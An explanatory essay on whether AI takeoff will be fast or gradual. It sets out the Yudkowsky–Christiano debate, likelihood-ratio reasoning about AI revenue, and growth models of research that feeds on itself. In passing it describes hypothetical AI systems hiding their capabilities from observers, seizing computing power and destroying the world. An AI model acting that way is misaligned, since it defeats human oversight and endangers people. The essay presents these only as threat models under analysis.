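# Fast and gradual AI takeoff: the claims that present evidence cannot yet test

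## What the fast and gradual views claim

AI takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence (AI) roughly as capable as skilled humans to AI far more capable than they are. People who study it disagree about how long it will take and what the world will look like when it begins. On the fast view, takeoff lasts days to a few months, and the world undergoes little large-scale change beforehand. On the gradual view, takeoff is continuous, and weaker AI transforms the world before the strongest AI arrives.

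Scott Alexander's essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) recounts the history of the dispute, which is older than today's AI systems. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson argued on a blog that an AI revolution would spread over decades, as the Industrial Revolution did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, expected it to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Paul Christiano, who researches how to keep AI systems under human control, later argued for the gradual view.

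How people should prepare depends on which view is right. If takeoff is gradual, researchers can test AI systems slightly below the human level, and governments have some time to respond. If it is fast, safety methods have to be ready beforehand, without first being tested on a nearly identical system.

### How AI research works

A modern AI system, or model, is a program that gets most of its abilities from training. During training, computers adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it performs well on a very large set of examples and tasks. AI research is largely a search for better ways to train models, and it runs in a cycle.

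A researcher starts with an idea, such as a new way to select training data. An engineer turns the idea into code. The team then tests the change, typically by training small models with and without it and comparing them. These experiments need specialised chips, so a company's supply of computing power limits how many it can run. Changes that work go into a full training run, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. The team then evaluates the new model and uses the results to decide what to try next.

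AI can take over this work piece by piece. An AI that does the coding turns a description of an experiment into a working program. One that runs experiments also starts the jobs, notices when they fail and repairs them. One that does evaluation designs tests and judges whether an apparent improvement is real. Choosing which ideas to test may be the hardest part to hand over, because thinking up ideas is easy compared with knowing which ones are worth running on scarce chips.

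The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecasting model from a group called the AI Futures Project, reduces the cycle to three ingredients:

- coding, which determines how quickly a team can implement its experiments;
- research taste, meaning skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them;
- experiment compute, the computing power available for trying things out.

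Once the chips are fully occupied, faster coding helps less and less, but better research taste still helps because the team learns more from each experiment.

When AI does some of this work, it can create a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research and that research produces better AI. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* include two slower branches of this loop. More capable AI earns more money and so attracts more investment, and it can speed up chip design, which makes computing power cheaper.

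### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, described a loop of this kind in 1965. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes the key paragraph. The argument has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
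3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

The third step is fairly secure, because if humans managed to design the first such machine, a better designer should be able to improve on it. The fourth step needs an extra premise, because design problems get harder. Each improvement might therefore be smaller than the one before, and the series might level off close to where it started. The philosopher David Chalmers called this premise a "proportionality thesis": within some class of systems, an increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Good also gave no estimate of how long one round of improvement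 takes, so someone who expects a gradual takeoff can accept the whole argument.

Yudkowsky restated the problem as a question about returns, asking how much an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to improve intelligence. To show how widely the answers can differ, he described the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's behaviour depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows without outside help if *k* is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, had given the same *k* on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

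Yudkowsky did not offer this as evidence about AI, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. He used it to sort opinions about the intelligence explosion into three cases:

- In a "fizzle", each further gain in ability costs exponentially more computing power. Reinvestment soon stops paying, and life goes on much as before.
- In a "combustion", AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, and no single system matters much. Yudkowsky attributed this view roughly to Hanson, who predicted that world output would come to double in somewhere between a month and a year.
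- In an "explosion", an AI improves its own software and acquires more hardware on short timescales, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

### The fast view

Yudkowsky defends the third case. His blog post *Hard Takeoff* (2008) gives several reasons, chiefly recursion. People have improved their tools and knowledge for thousands of years, but their brains have stayed roughly the same. An AI that does AI research also improves the intelligence doing the research. Yudkowsky compared the difference to that between collecting interest on a bond and using the interest to buy more bonds. He expected repeated self-improvement either to stall quickly or to keep accelerating, an outcome he called "FOOM". He thought growth at a pace comfortable for humans would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

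One reader objected that this was a false dichotomy because the growth rate in the bond equation can take any value. That is correct about the equation, since nobody can tell fast from slow without an estimate of the rate. Yudkowsky put the claim more modestly in the comments, arguing that humans regard only a narrow range of speeds as normal and that AI will probably be faster or slower than that.

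Yudkowsky's other reasons concern sudden gains that do not depend on recursion. Chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA with humans, yet only humans built a technological civilisation. He took this as a slight hint that general intelligence has a threshold, beyond which a few final changes make a very large difference. He also argued that if an AI needed fifty years to carry out its planned improvements, renting or seizing 10,000 times as much computing power would completely change its prospects, even if it became only ten times faster.

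In this account, the largest jump comes when AI can do AI theory the way human researchers do, which Yudkowsky expected to happen at about the time AI approaches human-level generality. He declined to put numbers on the trajectory, and some of the details are now out of date. He wrote of an AI rewriting its own source code, but the abilities of current models lie mostly in trained numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Self-improvement now looks more like running the research cycle to train a successor. The argument about recursion still applies, although experiments and training runs add delays that editing code would not.

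The fast view also holds that the world will look fairly ordinary until late in the process. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky expects regulation to keep useful but imperfect AI out of much of the economy. He has suggested, apparently in earnest, that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. An AI with aims of its own might also hide how capable it had become. Either way, economic statistics would give little warning.

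### The gradual view

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself, so somebody will probably build the worse version first. He argued that a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would still transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military capability as the better version. The most powerful AI would therefore arrive in a world that AI had already changed a great deal.

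He applied the same reasoning to recursion. Before any AI is great at improving AI, there will be AI that is mediocre at it and has already sped up research. The comparison with chimpanzees did not persuade him either. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a large gain in those abilities could have been easy to reach without occurring. AI companies deliberately look for useful abilities and should find such gains early. This reply weakens the analogy but does not rule out a threshold, and the two men debated the point again at length in 2021.

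Christiano also proposed a test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He similarly expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

World output currently grows just under 3% a year, so it doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Suppose output stands at 100 four years before the start of the first year in which it doubles. If growth stays at the present rate until that year starts, output reaches only about 112 and the takeoff is fast. If output has already reached 200 by then, the takeoff is gradual. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval starts. Otherwise every takeoff would count as gradual, because any year in which output doubles also lies inside a four-year period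 in which it at least doubles.

The test has the advantage of using a quantity that statisticians already track, but it measures the effects of AI, which depend on regulation and on how quickly businesses adopt new tools. The slides on the compute-centric perspective separate "capabilities takeoff", the speed at which AI itself improves around the human level, from "impact takeoff", the speed at which its effect on the world increases. AI could in principle improve smoothly for years and affect output suddenly at the end, which Christiano's test would classify as a fast takeoff.

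### What "slow" means

Many writers call the gradual view "slow takeoff", which is misleading. An economy that doubles in four years is growing more than six times as fast as today's, and Christiano considers that only the intermediate phase. He and Yudkowsky both expect powerful AI to lead to explosive growth eventually. Christiano also held that in a slow takeoff AI would affect the world more and sooner, because weaker systems would already matter.

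In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Alexander compares a continuous takeoff to the face of Everest, which is continuous but would still be a bad idea to ski down. Tom Davidson, the researcher whose work he was reviewing, estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. A later blog post, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, objects that readers predictably take "slow" to mean powerful AI is a long way off. It recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

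Nor is either camp certain. Alexander reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three.

### Before and after full research automation

Full research automation is the point at which AI systems can do all AI research without human researchers. Until then, people do some of the work, and their pace holds back the rest. In the automated regime that follows, the pace depends on the AI systems, the supply of computing power and how hard the remaining problems are.

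Both views allow AI to contribute more and more to research before research is fully automated, but they differ on what happens afterward. A supporter of the fast view expects AI to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months at most. The gradual view predicts a longer transition, in which AI systems of intermediate ability have large and visible effects. Christiano's test does not specify whether the four-year doubling starts before or after full research automation, so ordinary economic growth up to that point would not by itself refute him.

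Two questions about the automated regime are easily confused. The first is whether the feedback loop sustains itself, so that each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the last even with a fixed supply of chips. That depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than new ideas get harder to find. The second is how far capability rises above the human level, and how quickly.

A self-sustaining loop could still reach a limit after a short period of progress. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky accepted that physics sets limits but supposed that they lie far above the human brain. If the loop dies out, progress could continue because companies can keep adding chips. In some simulations with the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, AI goes from full research automation to superintelligence within months. In others, the intelligence explosion fizzles, and reaching superintelligence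 requires more computing power. Superintelligence here means AI whose lead over the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

The AI Futures Project defines two milestones on the way to the automated regime. Under its 2025 definitions, an Automated Coder can do all of a leading AI project's coding, replacing its entire coding staff. A Superhuman AI Researcher can also match the research taste of the top human researcher, making all human researchers obsolete. The time between the two depends on how much automated coding speeds up research and how good the Automated Coder's research taste already is.

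The group's later definitions describe a choice that a company would make. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines a company as having an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This standard is slightly easier to meet than making people obsolete, since human researchers might still add something to what the AI systems do, but it is close to full research automation because AI that meets it can carry on the research alone.

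As of December 2026, AI research has not yet crossed that line, though the feedback loop appears to have started. Lifland and colleagues think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Their forecast rests largely on an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

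## Why both views fit what has been seen so far

Nobody has yet observed the automated regime, so all the evidence on takeoff comes from the period before it. That evidence can favour one view only where the two lead to different expectations about the period, and they lead to the same expectations about most of what had happened by December 2026.

### When an observation counts as a test

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours the gradual view over the fast view. It is the estimated probability of the observation if the gradual view is right, divided by its estimated probability if the fast view is right. Multiplying the old odds of the gradual view against the fast view by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the observation doesn't help decide between the views.

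Suppose someone thinks the two views are equally likely. Suppose also that the chance of world output growing by 10% in at least one year before takeoff is 80% on the gradual view and 20% on the fast view (both numbers are invented). If such a year comes, their confidence in the gradual view should rise from 50% to 80%, because such a year is four times as likely on that view. If takeoff arrives without one, their confidence should instead fall to 20%.

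Better coding tools do little to distinguish the gradual view from the fast view. If their chance is 95% on the gradual view and 90% on the fast view, seeing them raises confidence in the gradual view from 50% to only 51%.

An observation discriminates between the two views if it is clearly more likely under one than the other. Surprise is a poor guide to whether it does. An AI system that proves a famous theorem may surprise people on both sides equally, in which case the proof hardly changes the odds between the two views.

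### What each side expected to see first

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff in an online chat. The transcript contains most of what each expected to happen before takeoff.

| Before takeoff | Christiano (gradual view) | Yudkowsky (fast view) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tools | Improve steadily and speed up coding a great deal | Might stagnate for five years or leap ahead within two |
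| AI's help with AI research | Doubles the pace of the whole field, then doubles it again sooner | Possible, but AI might go from mediocre to great at self-improvement in a month or an hour |
| AI revenue | Probably reaches trillions of dollars a year | A hundred-billion-dollar industry is possible, trillions unlikely |
| Investment | Grows so large that few promising ideas go unfunded | May be large and still miss the idea that matters most |
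| World output | Very likely grows by 10% in some year | Probably stays near its usual growth rate |

As of December 2026, coding tools have become much better, AI helps researchers, and the AI industry is very large. Christiano predicted all of this, and Yudkowsky's expectations were compatible with it. Their predictions conflict about trillions of dollars in AI revenue and rapid growth of the whole economy, neither of which has happened.

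Smooth trend lines are also consistent with both views. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. A minor journal reports progress on some benchmark in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200. The growth is regular, but nearly all of the effect comes in one year. Yudkowsky accepts that people may find such smooth curves in hindsight, but objects that nobody knows in advance where on the curve the dangerous abilities lie. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky should name a measure he does care about, and offered to predict gradual progress on that one too.

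### The search for a bet

Christiano opened the 2021 chat by saying that any predictions he could derive from Yudkowsky's views for 2015 to 2020 looked more wrong than right. Yudkowsky thought those years had gone further in the direction of his views than he had expected. They had watched the same AI research, so they tried to agree on a bet about the future, but did not find one in about two hours.

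One obstacle to testing the two views was disagreement over how to measure AI's usefulness. Christiano wanted to measure it by what people pay for AI, but Yudkowsky thought regulation would distort that measure. He pointed out that a vaccine already took only a day to design but years to get approved for sale. An AI that designed vaccines in an hour would therefore add little to economic output.

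Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether anyone can measure the speed of AI progress as a whole. Christiano suggested tracking how much computing power a fixed task requires, or how good the results are for a fixed amount of spending. Yudkowsky agreed that the first measure would be interesting, but doubted that it was relevant to anything important.

Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing on a bet when they discussed Codex, OpenAI's new coding model. Christiano guessed that its income would quickly reach a level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky would consider betting on almost any other outcome, and they discussed whether he should win if the income turned out "jumpier". They then found problems with this bet too, because programmers might adopt a much better tool slowly and competition might keep its price far below its value.

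Later revenue growth shows why the bet would have been hard to settle. Christiano's growth rate, a doubling every year from $10 million in 2021, gives $320 million in 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) rose from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025 and more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's models are widely used for coding, and one explanation in the article is that coding agents crossed a critical threshold in late 2025. Christiano's growth rate was far too low, and a threshold sounds more like Yudkowsky's jumps. But the AI industry became huge and visible before takeoff, as Christiano had argued it would.

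The last problem with betting was that Yudkowsky could not collect if he won. Christiano proposed a bet on 10% growth in world output within a year. Yudkowsky said such growth was possible under his model, but agreed that if AI clearly caused it, it would look like Christiano's forecast coming true. Alexander writes that the two worlds "look the same until you are dead," so no event before the end of the world would have supported Yudkowsky's forecast in the same way.

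Three months later, Yudkowsky and Christiano did find a question to bet on. They bet on whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the middle of the decade. Yudkowsky thought this slightly more likely than Christiano did. Because their probabilities were close, the outcome would be only weak evidence for either view, and Alexander was unsure how the question related to takeoff at all.

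### Yudkowsky's threshold

Yudkowsky said in the chat that his more confident claims are about what happens after AI passes a certain point. Before then, he expects turbulence and makes few predictions. He described that point in several ways, including by analogy to Fermi's reactor, as the moment when AI's "neutron multiplication factor" (*k*) passes 1.

In a nuclear reactor with a multiplication factor *k* of 0.999, a neutron from outside starts a chain of about 1,000 neutrons before it dies out. At 1.001, the expected chain grows without limit. The two values differ by only 0.2%, so someone who had seen only the weaker reactor might expect the other to produce slightly longer chains.

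Christiano thought AI would overtake human researchers when it could improve AI about as fast as they could. If humans take a year to double AI's capability, AI should overtake them when it also needs about a year, rather than only when it needs ten seconds. If some future system could improve itself explosively in a day, years earlier there should have been one that could do it in a month, and that system would have started the takeoff.

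Alexander found the reactor comparison confusing because AI research has no obvious counterpart to the neutrons a reactor loses. Any AI that can keep improving itself is past the threshold in some sense, and the question is how long each improvement takes. He also considered a possible reply from Yudkowsky, that an AI able to do two-thirds of groundbreaking AI research could do all of it. Alexander doubted this because interns do much of the work in some laboratories but still need a brilliant professor for the hardest problems.

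Events since then have weakened that reply. By METR's estimate, AI has roughly doubled one company's pace of progress while people still work there. The fast view could still be right if the remaining steps take very little time, but its supporters now have to explain why a stage that has already lasted a while would end so abruptly.

### Christiano's revenue arithmetic

In 2023 Christiano tried to derive a likelihood ratio from economic data. He reasoned that if the gradual view is right, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, so their earnings will almost certainly pass any smaller figure along the way.

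On the fast view, takeoff could come much earlier. One rough guess is that AI revenue just before takeoff would be somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion a year. At the low end, a few people in a basement would build the decisive system. The high end nearly matches the gradual view.

He then spread the fast view's expectation evenly over this range on a logarithmic scale, which gives every tenfold increase the same probability. There are six tenfold steps between $10 million and $10 trillion, so each gets one-sixth. If revenue reaches *R* dollars a year without a takeoff, the likelihood ratio in favour of the gradual view is

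6 ÷ (13 − log₁₀ *R*).

Christiano guessed that revenue would be about $1 billion in 2023, which is two steps into the range, or a third of the way through it. On the fast view, the chance of getting that far without a takeoff was two-thirds, and on the gradual view it was nearly 1, so getting there favors the gradual view by about 3 to 2. If revenue reaches $100 billion without a takeoff, it will be two-thirds of the way through the range, and the ratio will be about 3 to 1.

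He also thought revenue was on track to reach $10 billion within two or three years, if not sooner. By You and Bye's figures, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $30 billion a year later, passing $10 billion during 2025.

By more recent figures, Anthropic and OpenAI together had annualised revenue of $131 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) takes Anthropic's $81 billion from a regulatory filing. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts OpenAI's at $50 billion at the end of November. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion in August.

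| Annual AI revenue | Share of the range passed | Ratio in favour of the gradual view |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (Christiano's guess for 2023) | 33% | 1.5 to 1 |
| $100 billion | 67% | 3 to 1 |
| $131 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic, autumn 2026) | 69% | 3.2 to 1 |
| $200 billion (rough size of the whole market) | 72% | 3.5 to 1 |

The inputs are rough. Anthropic counts the full price when customers buy its models through a cloud provider, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Annualised figures can also exceed actual sales. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026), Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion a year. Using that instead of $81 billion lowers the ratio only from 3.2 to 3.1, because small differences have little effect on a logarithmic scale.

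The choice of range matters more. Christiano was willing to raise the upper end to $100 trillion, which adds a seventh step and lowers today's ratio to about 2.4 to 1. With the original range, someone who started at even odds would now give the fast view about a 24% chance.

### Does the fast view rule anything out?

Supporters of the fast view never agreed to treat all outcomes as equally likely. One critic of the calculation compared the fast view to the law of conservation of energy, which does not predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. It would be a mistake to read the law as saying that every possible half-life is equally likely, and then to count the measured value as evidence against it. A physicist would estimate the half-life from other knowledge.

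Someone who expects a fast takeoff can estimate AI revenue from the markets AI could enter. Translation alone was reportedly a $60 billion industry, and tourists were already using free online translators in the 1990s. The first billion dollars of AI revenue therefore shouldn't have surprised anyone, whatever they thought about takeoff.

The result depends heavily on when a supporter of the fast view expected takeoff. If they gave only a 10% chance to a takeoff before revenue reached today's level, the ratio is 100 to 90, or about 1.1 to 1. If they expected takeoff only after revenue reached $1 trillion, the lack of a takeoff so far is not evidence against their view.

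Christiano replied by asking on what principle AI could earn $1 trillion but not $10 trillion. Supporters of the fast view claim that weaker AI will not transform the world first, so they have to lose confidence at some point as AI revenue rises. If they do not say at what point, other people have to guess. He complained that, in practice, the view was compatible with anything happening until right at the end.

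The critic also doubted that language models were the right thing to measure. He expected them to level off as assistants to skilled people, and a different kind of AI to cause the takeoff. Christiano thought this made no difference, because takeoff would be gradual if language models transformed the world first, whatever kind of AI came afterwards.

Christiano's complaint is largely fair for the revenue seen so far, but it goes too far as a charge that no evidence could ever count against the fast view. In the 2021 chat he described a world with trillions of dollars in AI investment and probably trillions in revenue, and Yudkowsky called it "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model. Yudkowsky qualified this later that night, writing that a trillion dollars might go into what looked like AI research and the system that ended the world could still be a strange prototype off to one side.

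Spending on AI is now approaching the level Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power, although only $70 billion of it is due before September 2027. This is modest evidence for the gradual view, because Christiano predicted investment on roughly this scale and Yudkowsky found it hard to imagine. The most capable systems have also come from the companies that attract this investment.

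A claim can be true even if nobody can test it beforehand. But supporters of such a claim cannot treat each surprising advance in AI as confirmation, a practice Christiano objected to in 2021.

### Naam's missing explosion

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues against a fast takeoff, partly because he sees no sign of the acceleration that would lead to a runaway explosion. He still accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, and he expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of other technologies.

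AI had not fully automated research by September 2026, when the essay appeared. On Yudkowsky's account, the explosion comes after that threshold, and progress before it can look like almost anything. The chance of seeing no explosion by that date was therefore close to 100% on both the fast and gradual views. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the absence of an explosion is at most weak evidence against the fast view.

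The absence of an explosion counts against people who expected one before September 2026, but it shows they were wrong about the date, which is a separate question from speed. Christiano's gradual view also involves acceleration. In 2021 he described AI doubling the pace of the whole field, then doubling it again after perhaps six months, and again after three more. If AI had produced no acceleration by the time it was doing a substantial share of the research, that would count more against the gradual view than the fast one. METR's later estimate for Anthropic suggests that some acceleration had begun, at least at one company.

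Naam's better argument concerns the strength of the feedback loop. He estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Like measuring how far a reactor's *k* is below 1, this could be informative before any explosion occurs. If the estimate is right, it lowers the chance of a self-sustaining takeoff at any speed and favours the outcome Yudkowsky called a fizzle. But the estimate comes from data on a period when people still did much of the research, and applying it to automated research requires a model of how the loop changes as people drop out. Naam says that he could be wrong and that researchers need better data.

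### A takeoff in an ordinary economy

Until takeoff happens, evidence like Christiano's can only favour the gradual view. That view expects AI to change the economy substantially before takeoff is complete, while the fast view allows takeoff to come sooner. Each year without a takeoff therefore slightly favours the gradual view, but a takeoff that ran its course while AI had barely changed the economy would prove Christiano wrong.

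His own method shows how much this would matter. Suppose takeoff comes while AI revenue is between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. The even spread gives takeoff in that tenfold step a probability of one-sixth, or about 17%. The gradual view makes it very unlikely, say 2%. Someone who started at even odds would then favour the fast view by about 8 to 1, despite all the earlier revenue growth.

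If annual AI revenue triples every year from its current $131 billion, it will pass $1 trillion in a little under two years and $10 trillion in about four. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to do AI research on its own in 2027, when revenue on this path would be around $400 billion. Christiano said in 2021 that AI could earn a few hundred billion dollars a year just from money that technology companies already spent on research and development. By his account, then, revenue of that size would not show that AI had transformed the economy.

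Some argue that takeoff has already begun, because AI now surpasses most people in some fields and speeds up programming and mathematics. Others reply that, if so, it has begun in a world that AI has hardly transformed, which is much closer to what Christiano called a fast takeoff.

His formal test is easier to meet than that reply suggests. An economy that grows 3% a year for three years and then 83% in the fourth also doubles in four years, so takeoff could start in an ordinary economy and still count as gradual. Yudkowsky's own forecast, growth of about 5% a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone, would still count as fast.

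## Growth models of research that feeds on itself

Naam's estimate that the feedback loop is five to ten times too weak depends on some account of how research turns into better AI. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model of research in general, in which research effort produces new ideas but ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Several recent models of AI takeoff build on it.

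### The simplest model

Let S be software efficiency, or how much AI a company gets from a fixed amount of computing power. If S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally good model. Let R be research input, the amount of research going on at a given time. Jones's model then gives

growth rate of S = k × Rᵃ ÷ Sᵇ,

where *k* is a constant. The exponent *a* measures how well researchers work in parallel. Economists usually put it at 1 or below, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's effort. The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 1 and research input stays constant, the growth rate halves every time software efficiency doubles.

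Dividing *a* by *b* gives the returns parameter *r*. When research input grows steadily, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

After full research automation, AI systems supply all the research labour. A company with a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many AI researchers when software becomes twice as efficient, so R rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of R makes the growth rate proportional to Sᵃ⁻ᵇ. In the simplest case *b* is 1, so *a* equals *r*. With a unit of time that makes the constant 1, the equation becomes

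growth rate of S = Sʳ⁻¹.

If *r* is above 1, the growth rate rises as software improves, and progress accelerates by itself. If *r* is below 1, the growth rate falls. Growth is exponential only when *r* is exactly 1.

Each doubling takes 2¹⁻ʳ times as long as the one before it. That factor is about 1.23 when *r* is 0.7 and 0.76 when *r* is 1.4. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months in both cases.

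| Doubling of software efficiency | Months if r = 0.7 | Months if r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 14.8 | 9.1 |
| Third | 18.2 | 6.9 |
| Fourth | 22.4 | 5.2 |
| Fifth | 27.6 | 4.0 |
| First five together | 95 | 37 |
| First ten together | 363 | 46 |

With *r* at 1.4, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings take only about 50 months. Taken literally, the model implies that software efficiency becomes infinite a little over four years after full research automation. With *r* at 0.7, ten doublings take 30 years.

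After the first year, software is exactly twice as efficient as at the start in both worlds. By month 21 it has improved fourfold in one and about threefold in the other. The gap becomes obvious only later. By month 37 the improvement is 32-fold in one and sixfold in the other.

The example's assumptions somewhat favor acceleration. With *b* at 1, an *r* of 1.4 requires an *a* of 1.4, which would mean that researchers get more productive when more of them work at once. Keeping *a* at 1 and lowering *b* gives the same *r*, but the doublings after the first then take 9.8, 8.1, 6.6 and 5.4 months, and the whole series takes about 67 months.

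The value of *r* also doesn't determine how long takeoff lasts. An *r* of 1.4 with a first doubling of 12 months gives a transition of several years, far longer than the fast view expects. But full research automation might raise research input abruptly, because AI systems work around the clock and a company can run many copies. If research input jumped tenfold, the five doublings with *r* at 0.7 would take 19 months instead of 95. With *r* at 1.4, the whole series would take two months, or about seven if *a* is 1. The fast view therefore depends on a large jump at the start or a very high *r*. A loop that eventually fizzles could still produce a great deal of progress first.

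### Why steady progress does not reveal r

While humans do the research, research input grows because companies hire people and buy chips. If it grows at a steady rate, software efficiency settles into steady exponential growth whatever the value of *r*. Progress faster than this would slow down, because new ideas would become harder to find faster than research input grew, and slower progress would speed up as research input caught up.

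Suppose software efficiency has doubled every 12 months for years. To sustain that pace, research input must have doubled every 8.4 months if *r* is 0.7, or every 16.8 months if *r* is 1.4. The graph of software progress is the same straight line on a logarithmic scale in both cases, so estimating *r* also requires measuring research input.

This also explains why the threshold lies at 1. At full research automation with fixed chips, research input starts to grow at the same rate as software efficiency, doubling in 12 months. In the world where *r* is 0.7, research input had to double every 8.4 months to sustain software progress at that pace, so progress now slows. In the world where *r* is 1.4, it had to double only every 16.8 months, so progress speeds up. The graphs for the two worlds could be identical for decades, until the source of research labour changes.

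### When AI does only part of the research

People will not leave the research cycle all at once. Economists often simplify partial automation with the Cobb–Douglas form, in which a 1% increase in AI labour raises research input by *f*%, where *f* is the fraction of research tasks that AI performs. If AI does half of the tasks, 1% more AI labour raises research input by 0.5%. Parker Whitfill, an economist at METR, points out that the condition for an explosion then depends on the task share, because the loop sustains itself on fixed chips only if *f* × *r* is above 1. If *r* is 1.4, AI has to perform more than 71% of the tasks. If *r* is 0.7, even full automation is not enough.

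A loop below the threshold still speeds up research. If companies keep adding people and chips at the same steady rate, the long-run pace of software progress is its pace without AI's help divided by 1 − *f* × *r*. A doubling of the pace, about what METR estimates for Anthropic's progress overall, would fit equally well with an *r* of 1.4 and AI doing 36% of the tasks, or an *r* of 0.7 and AI doing 71%. Knowing how much AI has sped up research is therefore of limited use without knowing what share of the tasks it does.

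In the Cobb–Douglas form, enough AI labour on some tasks can make up for any shortage of human labour on the rest. This is a serious weakness, because an unlimited supply of code does not help a team that is waiting for someone to choose the next experiment. Whitfill notes that if AI research includes necessary tasks that only humans can do, those tasks will always hold back progress. In Benjamin Jones's (2025) model, the effect of AI on research depends on the strength of these bottlenecks, the share of tasks AI performs, and its productivity at them.

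In the strictest case, every task is necessary and people do them one after another. If AI does half of the work instantly, research goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Supporters of the fast view can point out that most of the gain comes from the last few tasks, so a company could go from a modest speed-up to an enormous one by automating just those. Supporters of the gradual view can reply that research first speeds up by factors of two, five and ten, and that each stage lasts as long as it takes to automate the next group of tasks. The strict case doesn't favour either view unless we know how quickly the last tasks can be automated.

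The simplest model counts AI labour as a quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Its alternative model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of computing power yields on those tasks. In this model, a company that improves only efficiency gets more research of the kind its AI can already do, but it needs capability gains to match a researcher like Radford.

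### The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement

In July 2026 nine economists, two of them at METR, released a set of models meant to connect this theory to data. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate four ideas that people often run together:

- A feedback loop exists whenever the output of a system later becomes an input to it. Most technologies have one. Better computer chips, for example, make better tools for designing chips.
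- Research is automatable when AI can make technological improvements on its own that are at least as good as those of human researchers, at equal cost. Companies might still employ humans, for instance because regulation requires it.
- Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.
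- An intelligence explosion, in their strict sense, takes capabilities to infinity in finite time.

None of these guarantees the next. The world with an *r* of 0.7 has a feedback loop and fully automated research, but its progress slows down.

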